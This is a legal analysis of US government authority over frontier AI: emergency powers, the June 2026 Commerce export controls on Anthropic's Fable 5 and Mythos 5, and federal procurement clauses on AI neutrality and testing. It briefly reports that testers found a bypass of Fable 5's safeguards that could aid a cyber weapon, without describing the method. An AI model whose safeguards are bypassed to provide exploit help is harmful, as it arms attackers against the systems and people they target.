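In 1979 the government used the Atomic Energy Act to seek an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge granted it, but a newspaper then published much of the same information and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the injunction was lawful. Officials could try the same approach with a model that gave out nuclear weapon designs, though the developer might satisfy the court by removing or blocking the nuclear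 material. The approach would not work against a model that was dangerous because of its hacking or biological knowledge. Mark and Scher discuss the Act as a pattern for a new law on secrecy in AI research.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if disclosure would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can go to prison. But the Patent Office can issue an order only if there is a patent application, so a developer can avoid one by keeping its methods as trade secrets. Even if a developer does apply, the application might describe a training method without covering the model it wants to release.

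### The arguments in a real emergency

Suppose officials learn on a Friday that a company will publish a model's weights on Monday. They have good evidence that the model can disable power grids, and the company refuses to wait. The president would have a serious argument for stopping the release under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Publishing the weights online would give the model to foreign governments and criminals, so the threat is partly foreign, and recipients abroad would acquire an interest in what they downloaded. The statute lets the president prohibit such a transfer, which would put him in the strongest position under Justice Jackson's analysis. Delaying one model for a few weeks is also far more limited than imposing worldwide tariffs. A judge with little technical knowledge and no independent source of intelligence might hesitate to overrule him over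 a weekend.

The company's best answer is that Congress considered foreign threats when it wrote IEEPA and still exempted information. If the exemption covers weights, the president cannot set it aside just because the information is dangerous. Truman also faced a wartime emergency, and the Court still held him to the limits Congress had set. Roberts quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, and the oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago. In practice, Congress can end an emergency only with enough votes to override a veto. A president who can stop a release by declaring an emergency could use the same power against a company he dislikes.

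The government's argument is strongest for a short delay in publishing dangerous weights, because publication makes them available worldwide and cannot be undone. It is much weaker for an indefinite ban on a hosted model, since the developer can refuse foreign users or switch the model off if the danger proves real. Even for weights, officials would probably try export law first, because it was written for transfers of technology and does not contain the Berman Amendment. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the legal basis for the June letter plausible, but argued that Congress must supply standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

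An emergency order might stop a release for a while even if it was unlawful. Lower courts ruled against Trump's tariffs but paused their decisions, so importers kept paying until the Supreme Court ruled, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That was about a year after the first tariffs, and a frontier model held back for a year would no longer be at the frontier. But courts can also move quickly. The judge in the TikTok case blocked the app store ban a few hours before it was due to begin.

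## Export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department effectively took a frontier model off the market after its release, the only time the federal government has done so. It used an export license requirement, which did not prohibit Anthropic from serving Americans.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

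On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Only American citizens and lawful permanent residents were exempt.

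HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* noted that the requirement took effect at once and would last until the department revised or withdrew it. Anthropic could apply for licenses through the department's usual online system. But it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while still evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

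On June 26, Lutnick loosened the controls so that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he lifted the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

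### Two accounts of the danger

Both sides agree that a tester reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The report came from researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They disagree about how serious the problem was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the administration's version, saying that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused, as Rozenshtein recounts. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. He called the export control a reluctant last resort. He also wrote that the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release "as soon as possible", according to InfoQ (2026).

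Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the results it had reviewed were minor and that other public models could match them. The company also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to bypasses, and that recalling every model with a narrow weakness would halt nearly all frontier releases.

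Anthropic wrote in its June 30 post that Fable 5 had in one case both found a software flaw and shown how to exploit it, a detail missing from its first statement. The company reported that every other model it tested could do the same, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5. It had still trained a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

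Outsiders have little evidence for judging between these accounts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the government based it on its own evaluation of the risks, and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center have tested both the old and the new safeguards and consider them extraordinarily strong. Kessler could still be right, because safeguards that are strong overall can have one weakness that worries officials.

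The government may also have had another motive. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic said nobody in the government had raised this with the company.

Hoefer's main concern is which standard officials applied. They could have asked whether Fable 5 let an adversary do something that other available tools did not, which is the standard Anthropic's defense depends on. Or they could have asked only whether the model had a dangerous capability, regardless of whether similar models existed. Hoefer takes the second standard seriously because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But nearly every frontier model would fail that test, and Rozenshtein writes that the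 government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Officials therefore do not seem to have applied either standard consistently, unless they had undisclosed evidence about Fable 5.

### The two provisions behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes the Commerce Department to require licenses for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check whether their product needs a license for a given destination. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of advanced models to the list. In May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule, and it has not enforced the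 rule.

BIS can also send an is-informed letter, which tells one company privately that a specified export now needs a license. The bureau does not have to propose a rule or invite public comment first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing broader public rules. The June letter was far broader because it applied to every foreign national.

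Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The statutory one, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier model could plausibly qualify, but it is less clear that the department followed the right steps. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a list of questions, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), including whether he had completed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, § 4817 requires before the department identifies a technology as emerging.

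Kessler testified the following month that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. He may be right about the letters, but the four members had asked about an earlier step, the decision that a technology counts as emerging, and his answer does not settle whether the department may skip that step.

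Lutnick also cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use an item for military intelligence in certain countries, or divert it to a military intelligence agency there. The countries include China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The *Harvard Law Review* essay points out that Lutnick did not identify the military intelligence uses he had in mind.

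The department could argue that controls on China alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence agency can get access through an accomplice in any country. That is a reasonable argument for looking beyond China, but it would apply equally to any useful software sold online. If a court accepted it without further evidence, the regulation's list of countries would have little purpose.

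### Whether a prompt and a reply are an export

A controlled item needs an export license only if someone exports it. Anthropic kept the weights of both models on its servers, so a customer in Toronto who sent Fable 5 a question received only text. Lutnick's restriction on "sending or taking" the models out of the country therefore did not obviously cover that use.

Officials would rely on the deemed-export rule for foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the release counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer in California who shows a Chinese colleague controlled chip designs may need the same license as one who emails them to Beijing.

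In export law, "release" means revealing technology or source code to someone, and a company can put a product on the market without doing that. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology is not one. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, source code or design. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that it would be "a considerable stretch" to call such an exchange a release of the model's technology.

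The government's most promising reply relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of extracting its models' abilities this way. If enough answers let a competitor reproduce much of what a model can do, each answer arguably transfers a little of the technology.

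The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a converted version called object code. An expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source, but the EAR explicitly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. It is hard to see why the possibility of distilling a model should matter more than the possibility of recovering source code. The government could answer that laboratories do distill models on a large scale. But distillation takes a vast number of queries, so the danger would justify limits on bulk use much more easily than a ban on a single query.

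Anthropic might also have invoked an exclusion for published software and information. The essay calls this plausible because so many people could use Fable 5. But the exclusion covers only material that the public can get and is free to pass on, and Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 without giving anyone a copy. The model's answers may not qualify either. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a reply composed for one user is not published to the world. The exclusion is a much better fit for weights that a developer has already posted for anyone to download.

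The department's own advisory opinions are harder for it to explain. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still on the bureau's website in June.

In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that existing law does not give BIS this power, since the bill would otherwise be largely unnecessary.

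A court might not find that persuasive. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument about a different ECRA bill, even though both houses had passed versions of that bill. Judge Katsas wrote that the bill could still be useful by settling the dispute, and that later proposals are not a legitimate guide to an earlier statute's meaning. The advisory opinions are better evidence against the June letter because they record how BIS understood its powers.

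### Weights, outputs and access

The strength of the government's case depends on what it was trying to control. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights, the content of its answers and any use of the running model separately:

| Object of control | Fit with export law | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Good: weights are probably technology, and a person who receives a copy has the whole model | Foreign employees who handle the weights and anyone abroad who receives a copy |
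| Outputs | Possible when an answer contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item | Foreign users who ask for that information |
| Access | Poor: BIS has long treated remote use of software as something other than an export | Every foreign user, whatever the request |

A control on weights would not have affected ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem and, over time, make it harder for American laboratories to recruit from abroad.

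The EAR's definition of "technology" supports the argument about outputs, because it includes information needed to develop or use controlled items, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote the Just Security article on outputs, tested models from four leading American developers. With an expert on arms exports, it found that every model produced information in at least one category that probably fell under the separate rules for military technology. The testers did not build anything to check that the information was correct. They argue that the developer is the exporter in such cases because it decides who can use the model, and that it could face civil penalties even if a user tricked the model into answering.

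If they are right, AI companies may already be breaking export law without any letter from Lutnick. But this theory supports blocking particular answers, and does not explain why a Canadian programmer should need a license to get help with a legal filing. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably catch the dangerous requests, which was the main fact in dispute. Lutnick also made the argument harder to use by naming the two models in his letter without identifying any category of output or any controlled item that such output would help someone make.

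The letter restricted access to the models, which is where export law fits worst, because the law was written for things that move from one country to another. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that hosted models send a capability across borders while the technology stays in the country. Mayer Brown adds that the department had apparently never before treated a whole AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

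On June 15, a day before Bloomberg released the text of the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that the order had a "facially plausible" legal framework. He reasoned that ECRA and the EAR cover intangible technology and that BIS can impose a license requirement by letter, but he thought it "far from clear" whether remote use of a model is an export at all. The text of the letter weakened the government's position, because Lutnick had based a worldwide ban on a regulation about particular countries.

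The department could have chosen a narrower approach. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category in its control list, to publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that every developer would know in advance which models might need a license.

### Why a court might not have stopped the order

The U.S. Code's *Title 50* exempts most of the department's export control work under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on public comment and judicial review. Anthropic therefore could not have asked a judge to cancel the June letter as arbitrary and capricious, though it could do so with the Pentagon's decisions.

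A company can still argue that the department exceeded its legal powers (acted *ultra vires*), but this rarely works. In *Changji Esquel*, the D.C. Circuit repeated an earlier description of such a claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate last attempt. The department had restricted exports to a Chinese spinning mill that it accused of using forced labor. The mill argued that ECRA did not allow the department to put companies on its restricted list over human rights.

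Judge Katsas rejected the argument. He wrote that a challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute, and that an ordinary misreading of the law is not enough. He also relied on a clause in ECRA that lets the department take "any other action" necessary to carry out the act, unless another law prohibits it. He gave officials extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security.

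A challenge to the June letter would have had particular difficulty meeting this standard. The most detailed objections rest on the department's own regulations, including the limits on what counts as a release, the exclusion of object code and the list of countries in § 744.22. Katsas doubted that a breach of an agency's regulations can support an *ultra vires* claim at all. A challenger would do better to argue that the statute gives the department power over exports and that using a hosted model is not an export. The judge would still have to find the department's error obvious. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision, which ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, would help less than usual because it rested on judicial review provisions from which ECRA exempts the department. Constitutional claims, including free speech claims, are separate.

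One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. The San Jose company makes drafting and case management software for lawyers. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, to which Anthropic was not a party, the company asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It called the harm to its business "existential". It claimed that the department had exceeded its powers under both ECRA and the emergency powers statute IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

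Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, as its law firm reported in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court has ruled on whether giving a foreigner access to a hosted model is an export. The government could easily withdraw another short-lived order before a judge reaches the merits.

### How the export license worked as a release license

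The government ended up deciding which Americans got Mythos 5 back first. On June 26, Lutnick approved a list of American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Under his first letter, an American company with only American employees did not need approval to use Mythos 5. But Anthropic had switched the model off for everyone and restored it only for the listed organizations, so other companies had to wait.

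Lutnick wrote on June 30 that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He added that the department could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic announced separately that it would give government testers early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could run their own evaluations before a broad release. Some of this continued nearly two years of work with officials, but an agency with licensing power would probably ask for much the same things.

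At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory take part in the voluntary review that Trump had ordered in June. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making major policy in private letters to individual companies.

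An export license can therefore have much the same effect as a release license when a developer cannot tell its foreign users from its American ones, though it is not a release license in law. A developer that could tell these users apart would still lose its foreign customers until it obtained licenses, and it would have to keep its foreign employees away from the model or risk the penalties that Lutnick threatened in June.

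## How the government sets terms for the AI it buys

Lutnick had to rely on export law to restrict Fable 5, and lawyers still dispute whether that law applied. An agency can usually set terms for the AI it uses by writing them into the contract.

### Why a buyer needs less authority than a regulator

To buy AI, the government needs money from Congress and the authority to make contracts, rather than the statute a regulator needs to restrict what other people do.

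Government lawyers often cite *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Company* (1940) to support the government's freedom as a buyer. A 1936 statute required companies that sold goods to the government to pay at least the prevailing minimum wage in their "locality", as determined by the Secretary of Labor. Secretary Frances Perkins set the minimum wages for the steel industry by treating large groups of states as single localities. Lukens and other steelmakers sued, arguing that she had misread "locality".

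The Supreme Court rejected the steelmakers' case without deciding whether the labor secretary had misapplied the wage rule in the 1936 law. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the government, like a private business, has the power "to determine those with whom it will deal" and to fix the terms of its purchases. He reasoned that Congress wrote the wage rule to guide the government's own agents, so a mistake in applying it violated no right of the steelmakers. But in 1952 Congress allowed court challenges to wage decisions under the 1936 law, and a losing bidder can now protest a contract award. *Lukens* is therefore better authority for the government's freedom to choose its terms than for the idea that nobody can challenge them.

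The president's main statutory power over purchasing comes from the Procurement Act of 1949, which Congress passed to give the government an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. The act lets him issue policies and directives that he "considers necessary" to carry it out. This power is broad, but courts have blocked some orders that they thought had too little to do with economy and efficiency.

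Agencies also have their own contracting statutes, one set for the Pentagon and another for most civilian agencies. These require an agency to state what it needs, let companies compete for the work and choose a supplier capable of doing it. An agency may include restrictive terms only to the extent that its needs require them or another law authorizes them. It can easily justify requiring accurate answers from a chatbot that its staff will use.

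### From an executive order to a contract clause

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. He wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how private companies' models work, but that it must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. The order covers large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. As Lee, Huffman and colleagues explain in *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (2025), agencies may buy only LLMs developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors must promise to comply. If a vendor breaks the promise and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor "decommissioning costs" for taking the model out of service.

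The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, had to turn the order into instructions for agencies. It issued them on December 11, 2025, three weeks late, in a memo called *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. Digital Policy Alert records that the memo will expire in December 2027 unless OMB's director acts.

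OMB asked vendors for documents about how they built and tested their models, and for a way for users to report bad answers. Hickok (2026) argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that these requirements are too weak. Vendors may evaluate their own models, OMB set no minimum level of detail, and user complaints go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. Agencies must change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most leading developers already had contracts. She also doubts that an LLM can meet a standard of truthfulness, because it reproduces patterns in its training data without checking facts.

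The Energy Department turned the memo into contract language on May 8, 2026, in an acquisition letter, an instruction to the officials who sign its contracts. The letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), makes compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment", and the attached clause makes it a condition of the department's duty to accept and pay for the work. A contractor promises that by default its system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", though a user can still ask for a partisan argument.

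Contractors have to test for bias, partly with "prompt pairs". A tester might ask the model to write a short profile of a Democratic senator, then one of a Republican senator with a similar record, and compare the tone. The clause describes the tests as both "Contractor provided" and "Government-defined", so it is unclear who writes them. The department is entitled to summaries of the results and can require free repairs, which partly answers Hickok's complaint about self-evaluation. A contractor that adapts another company's model must disclose its changes on request, but does not have to trace all the data behind the original.

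If the department finds a material breach, it gives the contractor written notice and time to fix it. If the contractor does not fix it, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract. The clause omits the decommissioning costs that Trump's order required. The letter excludes the contracts under which private operators run the department's national laboratories, because the department had not worked out how to apply the principles to research. It also excludes national security systems, though the department encourages staff to follow the letter there where they can.

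### The purchasing tools

An agency can impose the same demand at several points in a purchase. For example, an agency buying a chatbot might want vendors to let government testers examine their models.

An agency could make government testing a pass/fail requirement in the solicitation, the document that invites bids, or it could give extra points to vendors that let the government test their models. In a hypothetical competition, the agency scores three bidders out of 70 for quality and 30 for price. Ash gets 60 for quality and 18 for price, Birch gets 50 and 24, and Cedar gets 43 and 28. Birch and Cedar let the government test their models, but Ash refused.

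| Rule on testing | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 74 | 71 | Ash |
| 3 extra points | 78 | 77 | 74 | Ash |
| 10 extra points | 78 | 84 | 81 | Birch |
| Pass/fail | Excluded | 74 | 71 | Birch |

With a bonus of three points, Ash stays in first place because its model is good enough to make up for them. A bonus of ten moves it to last. It could still win by cutting its price enough to gain another seven points, whereas under the pass/fail rule it would lose even if it offered the chatbot free. Many agencies rate bids in words such as "good" or "acceptable" instead of numbers, but a preference works in much the same way.

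Tillipman thinks a scored advantage is often more powerful at first, because vendors change their behavior before anyone announces a mandate. She uses FedRAMP, the security review for cloud services, to show how a purchasing standard can become more binding. It began as OMB guidance, became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and later got its own statute.

Before signing a contract, the purchasing official must decide that the winning company is "responsible". This check covers the company itself, including its finances, record and integrity, and even the company with the best bid can fail it. Tillipman writes that an official could consider whether a developer took part in government testing if that bears on its security or its ability to do the work. A developer that refused testing on principle might still show in other ways that its model was secure.

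Once the parties sign, the agency relies on contract clauses. These matter more for AI than for many products because a vendor can update a model after the agency has tested it. The Energy Department's clause therefore requires contractors to give advance notice of changes reasonably likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. Contractors must also check each year that the system still complies.

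Under a flow-down clause such as the Energy Department's, even a small firm that supplies an AI component to another subcontractor has to accept the main contractor's terms. Main contractors may demand similar promises when there is no explicit flow-down clause, because they answer to the government for their subcontractors' work.

An agency can terminate a contract for default if the contractor breaches it, and may then charge the contractor for the extra cost of buying elsewhere. It can also terminate for convenience if it no longer wants the work, even when the contractor has not breached. The contractor is then usually paid for the work it has done, but not for the profit it expected from the rest.

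The False Claims Act can cost a contractor much more than the contract was worth. A company is liable if it submits a claim for payment that it knows is false, or if it acts with reckless disregard for whether the claim is true. The government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. If an AI vendor falsely certified that it had run bias tests and then sent an invoice, both the Justice Department and the vendor's own engineers could have grounds to sue.

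A false statement leads to liability only if it was material, meaning it could influence the government's decision to pay. The Energy Department's wording helps establish materiality but is not conclusive. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a requirement is not material merely because the government calls it a condition of payment. If an agency keeps paying despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material.

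This could make the neutrality rule hard to enforce. Hickok reports that civil society groups, including her own, warned OMB that xAI's model Grok was neither objective nor neutral, but agencies kept expanding its use. A vendor facing a lawsuit over its own model could cite such decisions, which would help most if the same agency had paid for a model despite knowing its faults. A court would also find it much easier to decide whether a company had run a test than whether its chatbot was neutral.

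### Terms for military AI

In a strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Hegseth gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He also ordered benchmarks for model "objectivity" and told officials to make them a primary criterion in choosing models. The benchmarks could work as a minimum requirement or a scored advantage, depending on how officials write each solicitation.

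The Pentagon's own policies would still limit what its staff did with a model, but the department can change them without asking a supplier. In June, for example, Trump told Hegseth in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to update the department's main policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. A developer that wants a permanent restriction therefore has reason to seek it in the contract, as Anthropic did.

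NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, covers intelligence agencies as well as the military. It tells them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable an AI system that national security staff depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also tells agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. They must do this as far as the law permits, including where such companies work as subcontractors. An agency can make an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

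Trump did not define the conduct that would end a contract. Most of the policies are instructions to agencies about adopting and testing AI, which a company cannot easily violate, but it could violate the provisions on disabling systems or those against developing AI that censors speech or embeds ideological bias. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the rule applies to companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, and many people see it as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

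That is probably what Trump intended, but the memorandum's wording doesn't fit Anthropic well. It refers to a company's "capability" to prevent use, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its restrictions on Pentagon systems. Officials could answer that a supplier can also interfere with military work by threatening to sue or refusing to provide new versions. They would have more trouble terminating for default if the objectionable conduct had nothing to do with the contract, since default normally requires a breach, but they could still terminate for convenience.

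The contractor law firm Ward & Berry, in *Harden It or Ship It?*, expects suppliers to face tougher certifications, audits and flow-down terms as a result. It also sees a problem with published weights, because anyone who downloads them can modify the model. But changing a downloaded copy does not change the one on a government server. An agency could keep a version it had tested and control who may alter it, which might protect the agency from the developer better than a hosted service would.

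### The General Services Administration's clause

The GSA's terms affect many agencies because it runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts they can order from without negotiating from scratch. On March 6, 2026, it released a draft AI clause for these contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have given the government a license to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", wording close to Hegseth's, and would have barred foreign AI.

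Vendors objected strongly, and a second draft in June left out the lawful-purpose license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize the use of" American systems, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections in August, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). They disliked the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles".

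The GSA issued the final text in late September as a class deviation, a departure from its purchasing regulations for a category of contracts. It took effect on October 19, but officials could use it immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6.

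The clause applies when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and the LLM handles government data. It generally doesn't cover a contractor that uses a chatbot only for its own internal work. Subcontractors have to accept the terms only if they handle government data, a much narrower requirement than the Energy Department's rule. Nvidia had argued for this limit, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

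The GSA also dropped most of the language about unbiased AI and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". A contractor now has to use "reasonable efforts" to make its model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. This standard is easier to meet than the Energy Department's, under which a contractor must "ensure" neutral answers, but it may not satisfy Executive Order 14319, which requires agencies to make contractors comply with both principles. A company that sells the same model to both agencies has to meet the stricter standard or maintain two versions.

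In other respects the final clause gives the government more power than the June draft did. The draft let an agency suspend a model until the vendor fixed its performance problems, but the final clause lets an agency suspend it at any time. Agencies may also run automated tests for bias, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else they choose. The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, increases its bias or makes it less accurate. It has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The clause overrides a developer's terms of service where the two conflict.

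If an agency ends an order because the contractor breached its terms, it can charge the contractor decommissioning costs of up to 25 percent of the order's value. That could be a serious sum on a large order, but some developers have sold AI to the government for almost nothing. Hickok reports that xAI agreed to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency over 18 months, a quarter of which is about ten cents. For such a vendor, the more serious risks are a bad performance record and the loss of later contracts at full price.

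The clause remains GSA policy until the agency withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. The GSA had not given a date for the rulemaking when it issued the clause. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that some earlier critics were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

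## Legal limits on what purchase terms may demand

The GSA's power to set terms for the models that agencies buy is fairly secure, but terms that apply to the rest of a vendor's business are harder to defend. A president who orders such a term across the government usually relies on the Procurement Act, and the federal appeals courts, called circuits, disagree about how much the act allows. Each circuit's rulings bind only the lower courts in its region.

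### The link to economy and efficiency

Under the more generous reading, the president may impose a condition on contractors if the condition has a "sufficiently close nexus", or link, to economy and efficiency in federal purchasing. The test comes from the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). To slow inflation, President Carter announced voluntary limits on wages and prices, including a ceiling of 7 percent a year on pay rises. But companies seeking federal contracts worth more than $5 million had to certify that they were following the limits. A company that broke them could lose its contract and become ineligible for others. Officials expected the rule to cover about $50 billion of purchases.

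Labor unions sued, and the court upheld the program by six votes to three. Chief Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that the program would hold down prices in negotiated contracts and that lower inflation would save the government money later. He accepted that an agency might occasionally have to reject the lowest bidder. He also said the program was not a mandatory price control, because it carried no civil or criminal penalties and nobody has a right to a government contract. But he stressed that the ruling depended on likely savings and did not "write a blank check" for the president.

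The D.C. Circuit later applied the test loosely. In *Chao*, it upheld President Bush's order on notices about union rights, which he defended by arguing that workers who know their rights are more productive. The judges admitted the link might seem weak but found it sufficient, even though the order might raise the government's costs. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and Virginia, was stricter in *Liberty Mutual v. Friedman* (1981). It would not let the Labor Department impose affirmative action rules on a company that sold workers' compensation insurance to contractors, because the connection to procurement costs was too remote.

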